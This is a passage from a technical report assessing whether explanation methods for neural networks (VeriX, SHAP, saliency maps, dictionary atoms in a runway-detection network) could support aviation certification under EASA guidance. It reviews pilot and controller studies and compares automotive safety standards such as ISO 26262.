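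If the engineer frees the markings first, the same steps give edges and lights. Both explanations are correct. A reviewer who saw only the earlier one might conclude that the classifier ignores the lights, although it relies on them whenever the markings are missing. The guarantee shows that the features in an explanation are sufficient for the output, but it doesn't show that the classifier never uses the other features.

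For pictures, letting the free pixels take any value is usually too strict, since someone could paint a second runway with them. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, therefore let each free pixel change only by a small amount ε. Their explanation is a set of pixels *A* such that:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ δ for every picture *x*′ that matches *x* on *A* and differs by at most ε elsewhere

Here *f* is the network and δ is the permitted change in its output, which is zero for a classifier. The set is again minimal, so freeing any pixel in it would allow the output to change by more than δ.

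The result depends heavily on ε. Suppose a classifier measures the contrast of each feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports a runway when 2 × edges + markings + lights exceeds 2.9. The current picture has contrasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, so the total is 3.2. The engineer frees the lights first, then the markings, then the edges.

| Permitted change ε | Lowest total with all three free | Explanation |
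|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 | None needed |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | Edges |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | Edges and markings |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | All three |

An applicant who could choose ε freely could make the explanation almost any size. The value of ε should come from a requirement, such as one that the output must tolerate brightness changes of up to 5%, so that the explanation is clearly linked to that requirement.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation. VeriX needs one check for each pixel, and each check on a typical network is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every case quickly. When Wu and colleagues ran VeriX on a desktop computer, it took an average of about three minutes for a small picture of a handwritten digit and 14 minutes for a road sign. They also tried it on an aircraft taxiing system whose pictures had only 27 by 54 pixels. A landing picture with 500,000 values would need more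 than 300 times as many checks, and each would be harder.

A later version of VeriX is faster because it tests pixels in batches. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) cut the average time per explanation for one digit-recognition network from 439 to 42 seconds. Engineers can also use a quicker checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer. When that happens, VeriX keeps the pixel it was testing in the explanation, which gets longer but remains true.

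Within its limits, VeriX offers the strongest faithfulness guarantee available, but this doesn't make its explanations easier to understand. In the taxiing pictures, the explanations included bare pavement because the network's answer depended on the centreline being absent there. A reviewer who hasn't been told this might take it for a fault. The guarantee also covers only pictures very close to the one explained, and VeriX produces an explanation whether or not the network's answer is correct.

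### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's attribution can fail completely as a prediction of how changing that feature would affect the output. Many people read attributions this way, assuming that changing a feature with a large attribution would change the output and that changing one with an attribution of zero would not.

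The theorem concerns a reader who sees only the attribution and uses it to test two hypotheses about a network, such as "slightly brighter lights have no effect on the output" and "they have an effect". It applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it gives the features add up to the difference between the present output and the average reference output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from a reference picture to the present one.

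For any such method, and any rule that the reader applies to its values, the theorem gives:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Each number is the worst case among the networks that fit its hypothesis. A reader who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so using the attribution is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and some of the reference data must lie outside the small range that interests the reader. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

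Two hypothetical networks show why the theorem holds. Both calculate the distance to the runway, and only the brightness of the approach lights affects their results. The lights are off in the reference picture.

| Brightness of the lights | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 900 m | 1,000 m |
| 0.49 | 1,000 m | 990 m |
| 0.50 (present picture) | 1,000 m | 1,000 m |
| 0.51 | 1,000 m | 1,010 m |
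| Attribution to the lights | 100 m | 0 m |

Completeness requires each value in the last row to equal the present output minus the reference output. Network 1 therefore gets a large value even though small changes in brightness don't affect its output, while Network 2 gets zero even though every change of 0.01 shifts the runway's position in its output by ten metres. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the present value and any attribution, some network has both.

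The theorem concerns the worst case, so training may never produce such networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random. Under their conditions, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction of change for at least a quarter of the curves. In their experiments with trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on most tasks.

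They also cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that a method whose values change only gradually can give wrong advice near the boundary between two decisions, where the correct advice switches suddenly. A strict stability requirement could therefore favour an explanation that is wrong where the network's answer is most doubtful.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a more negative result, that linear attributions fail even for very simple functions when the features in one group are correlated. It also reports a positive result for attributions to groups of features. This is a reason to assess the whole left edge of a runway in a picture as one feature instead of as hundreds of neighbouring pixels.

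The theorems leave several useful options. Attributions work for linear models, and the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with a feature, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to abductive explanations, which aren't complete and linear attributions. Engineers can also run the network many times and observe the effect directly. If *L* limits how steeply the output can change, δ is the range they test and ε is the effect they are looking for, Bilodeau and colleagues show that *n* random trials on one feature can find it with probability:

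1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

If 2ε / (*L*δ) is 0.01, 300 trials give a 95% chance of detecting the effect, and the test produces no false positives. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. In one example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of such effects, which would take just over half an hour on a network that processes ten pictures a second. An applicant who wants to know whether the lights matter would do better to test changes to the lights than to interpret an attribution.

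### One output or the whole model

EASA lets the applicant choose methods for the "item and/or output level". An accident investigator needs to understand one output, while a certification specialist has to judge outputs that the network has not yet produced. Explaining single outputs is much easier, because a local approximation has to match the network only in a small region around one picture. LIME, a widely used method of this kind that Cima and colleagues describe, formally looks for the simple model *g* that minimises:

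(error of *g* near the picture) + (complexity of *g*)

A larger region increases the error or requires a more complex *g*, so an applicant who uses such a method should report the region's size and how well *g* fits inside it. Without those figures, the specialist can't tell whether the explanation applies to the next picture.

Valentin and colleagues propose a way to assess the whole model. Their network divides each picture into 256 square patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A final step with only about 1,500 weights turns these descriptions into the locations of the runway's four corners, so the network does nearly all of the runway detection while producing the descriptions. The researchers broke the descriptions down into 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, with at most eight in each patch.

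They then separated content from style. Their pictures came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. They classed an atom as content, such as runway edges or threshold markings, if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, and as style, such as a colour palette, if it appeared mainly in one or two. They argue that an acceptable network should rely mostly on content.

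The network relied on content for 82% of its result. A second version, trained from scratch, reached 80%, but its typical error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't explain this difference. The score therefore did not meet the criterion of revealing a defect in this first comparison, and both networks would have met a pass mark of 75%.

The labels also depend on the four sources being different enough. Valentin and colleagues warn that if all four had clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies would count as content. An atom that responds to approach lights would also count as content if the lights were on in every picture, so the fault that the explanation should expose could receive a good score. Valentin and colleagues suggest specifying beforehand which atoms should be content, checking that the atoms cover enough of what the network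 represents, and repeating the analysis after retraining. These steps would address the link to a requirement, coverage and stability, respectively.

A monitor also uses the atoms, rejecting a picture if too few useful ones are active. With about 34 atoms, the monitor scored a picture with the runway higher than one without it in 96% of random pairs. The pictures without a runway were crops that left out all four runway corners. A wet runway in low sun would be a harder and more relevant test.

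### Evidence, test ideas and tool qualification

How good an explanation has to be depends on what the applicant uses it for. Cima and colleagues regard several visualisation methods only as sanity checks, which may uncover a fault but can't guarantee correct behaviour. For example, noisy patterns in a network's first layer may indicate that it needs more training, but clean patterns don't show that it has had enough.

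If engineers use explanations only to find new tests, an unfaithful one wastes some of their time and may lead them to miss a fault, but they still run every required test. If the applicant presents the explanation as evidence, or drops a test because of it, an unfaithful explanation can let a fault into service. The six criteria should be much stricter in the second case.

DO-178C makes a similar distinction for software tools. If a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody checks its output, the applicant must qualify it, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its purpose. The companion standard, DO-330, has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. Neither document was written for explanation tools, but their rules suggest the following treatment.

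| Use of the explanation tool | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Suggests extra tests, which engineers then run | No qualification |
| Automates a required check of the network, with nobody checking the result | TQL-5 |
| Also justifies leaving out other checks or tests | TQL-5 at levels C and D, TQL-4 at A and B |
| Explains outputs to the pilot in flight | Part of the airborne software, with its own assurance level |

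Qualification would show that a tool calculates what its requirements specify, such as a Shapley value, but not that a Shapley value answers the specialist's question. A qualified tool could still give Network 2 in the earlier example a value of zero.

Methods that use random samples, such as LIME and many versions of SHAP, can give a different explanation each time they run on the same input. The applicant would have to record the random seed and show that the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

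Engineers can check part of VeriX's output without trusting the tool. For each pixel in the explanation, a completed check produces an altered picture that changes the network's output, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that picture. VeriX also claims that the network's output stays the same across infinitely many pictures in which the remaining pixels change, and engineers can't run the network on all of them. Qualification should therefore concentrate on the program that proves this claim.

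### Levels A and B

EASA doesn't yet accept networks at these levels, so nobody has had to agree on what explanations would have to show there. Explanations of single outputs can't provide this evidence, however faithful they are, because there would be too many to review. Testing the landing aid without a monitor would take 15 million landing approaches. If a specialist spent one minute on the explanation for each, the review would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years.

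Explanations at levels A and B would therefore have to support statements about whole regions of the operational design domain. For example, an applicant might prove that changes in the approach lights don't move a corner by more than one pixel under any permitted condition. Current tools can't prove this for a network that takes full camera images as input.

An explanation method's ability to reveal defects would matter most, because engineers still lack a replacement for structural coverage at these levels. An applicant could test this ability by planting faults in some copies of the network and giving all of them to reviewers who don't know which are faulty. To show with 95% confidence that the method finds at least 99% of such faults, the reviewers would have to find about 300 in a row. But engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, while structural coverage can also expose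 unexpected code.

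## Do present explanation methods pass that test?

In published experiments, some explanation methods meet one or two of the six criteria, mostly for networks that classify everyday photographs. The closest aviation experiment examines a network that locates runway corners, but the experiment's main score could not distinguish a good network from a worse one. Studies with pilots and controllers have mostly measured workload and acceptance. In one study that measured decisions, most pilots who received recommendations chose a poor airport.

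### Maps from networks that know nothing

If a heat map explains a network, it should change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests. In the first, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, until no learned weights were left. In the second, they trained a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. In both tests, they compared the resulting maps with those of the normally trained network.

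They used networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
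| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Combine the gradient with the values of the pixels | Mixed |

The guided backpropagation maps did not change even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. On a landing picture, an edge detector would outline the runway. A certification specialist could therefore see a convincing map from a network that had learned nothing about runways.

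The mixed results came from the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. In one example, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs were scrambled almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A reviewer who looks only at how strongly each pixel is marked would miss the change in signs. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method that fails the tests can't help engineers debug a model, because its maps don't depend on what the model learned.

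### What later work corrected

Researchers soon found that the tests were less decisive than they had seemed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise gets an excellent score. The tests reward a low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and a common similarity measure, SSIM, contains this factor:

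(2σ*ᴀʙ* + *C*) / (σ*ᴀ*² + σ*ʙ*² + *C*)

Here σ*ᴀ*² and σ*ʙ*² are the variances of the two maps, σ*ᴀʙ* is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero. If their variances are 0.05 and *C* is 0.0009, a usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the factor is about 0.009, compared with 1 for identical maps. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore pass easily. This may partly explain the gradient's good result, because gradient maps of large networks are noisy.

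The opposite error is also possible. When engineers randomise only the top layers, the lower ones still detect the same shapes. If those lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake unmarked before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer. In one such network, Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer and found that the outputs were still strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that hardly changed would be correct.

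This defence is much weaker for a map that stays the same after engineers randomise every layer, as the guided backpropagation maps did in 2018. But guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the marked areas and measured the effect on the output, possibly because photo classifiers often rely on the outlines of objects, so a map of edges is frequently right by luck. Such a map would still be wrong for a landing network that relies on the approach lights.

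Whether a method passes also appears to depend on the network, the task or the pass mark. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) applied the randomisation test to networks that read chest X-rays, and both guided methods passed. The pass mark was the average similarity between 50 pairs of maps chosen at random, so a map passed if randomising the network changed it at least as much as switching to another patient usually would.

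In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradient unmodified responded to randomised weights, including two related to SHAP. The same experiments suggest caution about relying on stability, because the maps of a network made useless by randomisation were about as stable as those of a trained one. As the researchers randomised more layers, a measure of unfaithfulness rose sharply, but a measure of how much the maps change with small changes to the picture stayed almost the same.

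Building the explanation into the network may help. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to let engineers read off each image patch's contribution. The maps of these contributions changed greatly when the designers randomised the network's weights, but random noise would also have passed that check.

The randomisation test is an easy first check for an applicant. If a map stays the same after engineers randomise every weight, the applicant needs a very good explanation. If the map changes, it still has to pass a test in which engineers alter the marked parts of real pictures.

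### When two methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that explanation methods often disagree, so an assessor may not gain confidence by running several and comparing the results. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which reviews the study, it compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

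Krishna and colleagues also measured agreement on only the most important features. Suppose one method ranks runway edges first, threshold markings second and approach lights third, while another ranks markings first, edges second and shadows third. Two of the top three features are the same, so feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same place in both lists, so rank agreement is zero. Feature agreement is always 1 if the lists include every feature, so an applicant who reports it has to keep the lists short.

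Explanation methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. For example, a model might compute 3 × edges + 2 × markings + lights, where each term is the brightness of that feature. The values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 in the present picture and all zero in the reference picture.

| Feature | Gradient | Contribution relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 3 | 0.3 |
| Markings | 2 | 0.6 |
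| Lights | 1 | 0.9 |

The two rankings are exactly opposite, and both are correct. The gradient shows which feature would change the output most if made slightly brighter. The last column, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP would also give here, shows which feature accounts for most of the difference in output from a dark picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that most reported disagreement is of this kind. A difference between methods is informative only if they use the same output, features, reference and way of altering the input.

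*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also examines the choice of reference and warns that it can lead to misinterpretation. The study used simulated data so the researchers could check whether a method assigns relevance correctly.

These findings weaken any argument that an explanation is right because another method gives a similar one, since two methods can agree because both outline edges. An applicant can also try six methods and submit the one whose map looks best. EASA could prevent this by asking the applicant to name the method, the reference and the question in the agreed means of compliance, before anyone has seen a map.

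### Networks with a known fault

Adebayo and colleagues deliberately gave a network a severe fault by training it on shuffled labels. For a picture of the digit zero, the network's guided backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers thought an analyst could also mistake the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate ones. But they compared the maps and did not ask reviewers to identify the faulty networks, so they did not measure a detection rate or false-alarm rate.

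The faults that matter for certification are also harder to spot. A network that relies on approach lights gives correct answers on most pictures, and its maps would mark something close to the runway. This fault is much easier to find for reviewers who already suspect the lights than for those who must notice it unprompted, so a trial should report results for the two groups separately.

If faults are uncommon, even reviewers with good detection rates would raise many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 networks have a hidden fault, and reviewers using explanations find 80% of the faulty networks and clear 90% of the sound ones, they would flag 40 faulty networks and 95 sound ones.

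| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 50 faulty networks | 40 | 10 |
| 950 sound networks | 95 | 855 |

About 70% of the flagged networks would be sound, which is acceptable if a flag only leads to an extra test. Among the cleared networks, about 1.2% would still be faulty, compared with 5% before the review. The review would be useful, but it would not justify dropping a test that could find the same fault.

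### The runway network taken apart

The study by Valentin and colleagues is closer to what an aviation applicant would need, because it examines the network's internal representations of runway pictures instead of producing a separate map for each output. The network divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide. For each runway corner, its last step scores every patch, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the patch centres. The network can therefore place a corner more precisely than the size of a patch. For example, if two neighbouring patches have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and all the others have zero, the corner is 3.5 pixels from the centre of the first patch.

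Valentin and colleagues simplified the task in two ways. They assumed that another program had already found the runway and cropped the picture around it. About 64% of the pictures came from airports with parallel runways, so the researchers also painted a small coloured square in the corner of the picture to indicate which runway to use. The results therefore don't cover finding the runway or choosing the right one.

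#### From atoms to a score

To find the atoms, the recurring patterns in the network's descriptions of patches, the researchers wrote each description as a sum:

description ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*₅₁₂*d*₅₁₂, with at most eight of the *x* values different from zero

Each *d* is an atom, and each *x* is how strongly that atom appears in the patch. The K-SVD algorithm alternates between finding the best few atoms for each description and adjusting the atoms to fit the descriptions better. They ran it on about 237,000 descriptions from 47,472 test pictures. The atoms accounted for more than 90% of the variation in a separate batch. The analysis does not cover the remaining variation, which could include a rare but dangerous cue.

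An atom's unevenness across the four image sources was measured as the standard deviation of its four activity rates divided by their mean. An atom active in 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches gets about 0.07, while one active in 1%, 1%, 1% and 37% gets about 1.6. The half of the atoms with the lowest values counted as content.

Under this cut-off, half of the atoms count as content whatever the network has learned, so a network with mostly unsuitable features would still have 256 "content" atoms. Because the label depends on an atom's rank within its own network, it can't serve as a fixed standard for comparing networks.

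Each atom's reliance score is the product of how strongly the last step responds to it, how often it is active, and how strong it is when active. If the last step's response to an atom is 2, and the atom is active in 5% of patches with strength 3, its score is 2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.3. Valentin and colleagues propose using the content atoms' share of the total score as evidence.

The score can credit atoms that have no effect. The last step depends only on differences between patches, so adding the same amount to every patch's score leaves the weights unchanged. An atom equally strong in all patches would therefore never move a corner, but it could still have a high reliance score, and it would count as content if it appeared in all four sources. Engineers could check for this by removing one atom at a time and measuring how far the corners move. Valentin and colleagues leave such experiments for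 future work, so the score's faithfulness is still unproven.

#### What the measurements showed

The main network started from a model already trained on 142 million general images, unlike the version trained from scratch. The researchers trained each version five times.

| | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error on training pictures | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Mean error on test pictures | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
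| Reliance on content | 82% ± 5% | 80% ± 4% |

The two versions did almost equally well on the training pictures, but the second did much worse on new ones. One likely cause of such a gap is that a network has learned accidental features of its training data, which the reliance score should detect. Yet the two versions' reliance scores are statistically indistinguishable. This result isn't enough to dismiss the method, because it covers only two networks and the gap may have another cause.

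The researchers also showed the patches that most strongly activated four content atoms and four style atoms. The content atoms responded to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon, which is encouraging. But the researchers showed only eight of the 512 atoms, from a set they describe as "slightly curated", so these examples don't meet the coverage criterion.

#### The link to EASA's objectives

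Valentin and colleagues read EASA's guidance as calling for a monitor of the system's "situation representation", its internal account of the circumstances, in addition to the monitoring of inputs and outputs under EXP-05 to EXP-07. They link this additional monitor to objectives HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05. They argue that engineers already have ways to monitor inputs and outputs but not this internal account, and they propose using the atoms to monitor it.

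The link is plausible, but it is the researchers' own interpretation. EASA adds most of its human-factors (HF) objectives for systems with more authority than a display that shows a position. An applicant would have to ask EASA whether a list of active atoms is a situation representation in the intended sense.

In the atom-based monitor, an active atom can only make the monitor more likely to accept a picture, so an engineer can see which missing atoms led to a rejection. This is an advantage over monitors that only flag a picture as unusual. Of the roughly 34 atoms the monitor selected, 78% were content atoms, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice.

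The monitor scored 96% for ranking pictures with a runway above those without, but this doesn't show how many pictures it would reject in use. If the scores it gave to each kind of picture followed bell curves of equal spread, a monitor set to reject 1% of the pictures with a runway would catch only about 56% of those without. A setting that caught 89% would also reject 11% of the pictures with a runway.

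More importantly, the test didn't measure whether the monitor catches pictures in which the runway is visible but the network places its corners badly, an error that could lead a pilot to land short. The researchers also built the atom dictionary from the test pictures, including those they later used to evaluate the monitor. An applicant would need fresh pictures for that evaluation.

### Pilots who received good and bad advice

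The test of an explanation for end users is whether they make better decisions with it, especially when the system is wrong. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this. They gave 32 airline pilots a tablet that compared airports for a diversion, and had them fly three emergencies in a simulator. Eight pilots used each of the four versions of the aid.

In the third scenario, a power cut had closed the destination, Hamburg. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it had no information about traffic. Hanover was running out of space because so many aircraft were diverting there. The researchers counted the pilots who chose Hanover without considering the shortage of space.

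| Version | Chose Hanover |
|---|---|
| Table of airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations in the emergency, with possible problems highlighted | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights throughout the flight, without recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights throughout the flight, and recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |

Only the increase from one to six was statistically significant, and the groups were so small that its size is very uncertain. The pilots also knew that the aid used nothing outside the table. In the recommendations group, three pilots worked out their own options first, and two of them thought of the traffic.

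The highlights were accurate but misleading. The aid marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways as unimportant, but several with highlights found the red hard to ignore and looked more favourably on Hanover. A faithful explanation of the recommendation would not have helped much either, because it could list only the factors the aid had used, and the pilots needed to notice one that was missing.

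The aid did help when its advice was good. After an engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose the airport that the aid favoured, and pilots using the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those using the plain table. In interviews, 17 pilots wanted to know exactly what the figures included, such as whether the time to an airport covered the approach. Only three wondered why the aid had recommended a particular airport. To meet EASA's objectives for end users, designers might do better to state clearly what the system leaves out than to describe how it weighs the factors it includes.

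The study did not compare the same recommendation with and without an explanation, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside aviation, did. Explanations in plain language increased appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But they did not measurably help people catch the system's mistakes. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

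### Controllers' workload, acceptance and diagnosis

Most studies with air traffic controllers do not include cases where the advice is wrong. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2025), Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues tested a program that proposes new routes for aircraft on conflicting paths. Eleven experts and ten students used it in two forms. One showed only the proposed solution, and the other added a heat map of the routes the program had explored, with safe ones in green and unsafe ones in red.

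| Measure | *p* for the effect of the heat map |
|---|---|
| Mental workload, from brain activity | 0.034 (lower with the map) |
| Willingness to use the tool | 0.048 (higher with the map) |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | 0.070 |
| Perceived effect on work performance | 0.620 |

A *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the map had no effect. With four measures, a common correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0125, and none of the results meets it. The interviews also conflict with the questionnaires, since the experts ended up preferring the version without the map and worried that the map would clutter their screens. Lower workload could mean that the map made the solution easier to check, or that the controllers checked it less. The study doesn't show which, because Cartocci and colleagues did not report whether the controllers'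 decisions were better.

In a larger study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed the responses of 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The controllers received advice as a line showing the new heading, alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with the diagram and a text giving the intended distance between the aircraft. The extra information had no significant overall effect, though responses tended to be less favourable with it.

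Westin and colleagues give a sensible reason for this. A controller who knows the intended distance can compare it with the distance they prefer, and change the advice if the two differ. In one scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual distance was close to the program's typically left the advice unchanged, while the others typically changed the distance by about 2.6 nautical miles. The explanation may have worked even though it made some controllers less likely to accept the advice, so acceptance is a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

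In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) recorded what controllers said while watching two programs direct simulated traffic. The displays marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant, and one program's display also showed its plans. These displays let the controllers diagnose some mistakes, such as a program treating a faster aircraft as a threat to the one ahead when the gap was closing at only 12 knots. The controllers trusted a program less when it repeated a mistake.

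This is the best sign that displays can help professionals find faults, and the lost trust was justified. But the results are preliminary. Procter and colleagues had no comparison group without the displays, and they did not count the mistakes the controllers missed.

### Results against the six criteria

| Criterion | Best result so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | VeriX proves which pixels fix the output of a small network, for pictures close to the one explained | A proof for full camera pictures, and a test that removes atoms from the runway network |
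| Stability | The runway network's reliance on content varied by only about five points between training runs | A check that the same atoms reappear after retraining |
| Coverage | The runway analysis used 47,472 pictures | Real flights, and results for each condition, such as low sun |
| Link to a requirement | In VeriX, the permitted change to each pixel can come from a requirement | An agreed pass mark for reliance on content |
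| Comprehension | Controllers understood some mistakes of two traffic programs | A test of whether specialists can predict a network's output |
| Power to reveal a defect | Randomised weights expose some unsuitable map methods | Detection and false-alarm rates for realistic faults |

The evidence is strongest for small networks, because engineers can prove statements about them. For photo classifiers, researchers have good ways to reject a bad explanation method but no equally good way to confirm that a method is faithful. For a camera-based landing aid, the analysis of atoms is a promising source of new tests, but it does not yet meet the criteria of being faithful or revealing a defect.

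The user studies add little to the case for explaining neural networks. Zhang and colleagues used a hand-tuned scoring formula, Cartocci and colleagues used a search algorithm, and the programs that Procter and colleagues studied followed rules or optimised routes. Some of the advice in Westin and colleagues' study came from a neural network, but the display explained the intended distance between aircraft, not how the network had chosen it. None of these four studies addressed whether pilots or controllers would make better decisions with a faithful explanation of a network.

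## How do road, industrial, rail and medical standards handle the same problem?

Engineers who build cars, industrial plant, railways and medical devices also grade a function by the harm it could do, and they have the same difficulty with designs learned from data. But they set the grade differently. For a car, it depends partly on how often a dangerous situation arises and whether the driver can escape it, while for a chemical plant it depends on how much risk the function has to remove. Explanations have a much smaller role in these fields than in EASA's guidance.

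### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the main standard for electronic safety in cars. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, the reverse of aviation's order. QM, the category below A, requires only the manufacturer's ordinary quality management. Engineers rate each dangerous event on three scales.

| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
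| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | More than 10% | – |

Each scale also has a zero, for events that need no ASIL. ISO 26262 gives the result in a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

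In this example, an automatic braking system uses a camera network to detect pedestrians, and the driver remains responsible for braking. An assessment might include these events, with invented ratings.

| Event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there, with another car close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
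| The same, but separate software limits how much speed the car can lose | 2 | 4 | 3 | C |
| The car fails to brake for a real pedestrian | 3 | 2 | 2 | A |

In the first row, the driver behind has almost no time to react. In the last row, exposure is low because pedestrians seldom step out in front of any one car, and the assessor assumed that most drivers would brake without the system's help. A stricter assessor could argue that the system matters only when the driver has failed to react, and so rate controllability at 3, which would give ASIL B.

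Either way, the false alarm has a higher level than the missed pedestrian. This gives developers a reason to make the network report pedestrians only at high confidence, which reduces false alarms but makes it miss more people. Someone also has to set a limit on misses, which the ASIL doesn't supply. Like the aviation rules, ISO 26262 has numerical targets only for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D.

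ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A network that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian has no broken part and may be running exactly as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits but does not assign automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs). The most likely failure of a learned component therefore falls largely outside the standard that sets its ASIL.

### Splitting ASIL D into B and B

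Car makers can split a level between independent parts, much as aircraft makers can. They may replace an ASIL D requirement with two redundant requirements rated B and B, C and A, or D and QM. They keep the original level in parentheses, as in B(D) or C(D), because the integration work and the hardware target stay at level D.

Suppose the car brakes hard only if the camera network detects a pedestrian and, in the same place, a radar with hand-written software detects an object. Both have to be wrong for the car to brake unnecessarily, so each can be ASIL B(D). If each raises a false alarm in one scene in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both do so in one scene in a million.

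However, the car now misses a pedestrian whenever either part does. If each part misses 5% of pedestrians independently, the pair misses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The split makes the level D event much rarer but almost doubles the rate of the level A event.

Independence is as hard to show here as in aviation. A van with a life-size picture of a person on its rear doors could fool the camera and radar together, because the camera would detect a person and the radar would detect a solid object. The radar confirms only that something is there, not that it is a pedestrian.

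ISO 26262 is looser than the aviation rules in two ways. Engineers can split level D into D and QM, which lets a network with no ASIL run beside a level D monitor, whereas in aviation no member of a catastrophic failure set can go below level C. They can also split a level more than once. For example, they can split D into C(D) and A(D), and then C(D) into B(D) and A(D), which leaves no part above B.

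### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) fills part of the gap between malfunctions and poor performance. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It applies to series-production road vehicles except mopeds and focuses on machine learning. The risks it covers include those from "output insufficiencies", outputs that aren't good enough even though nothing has broken.

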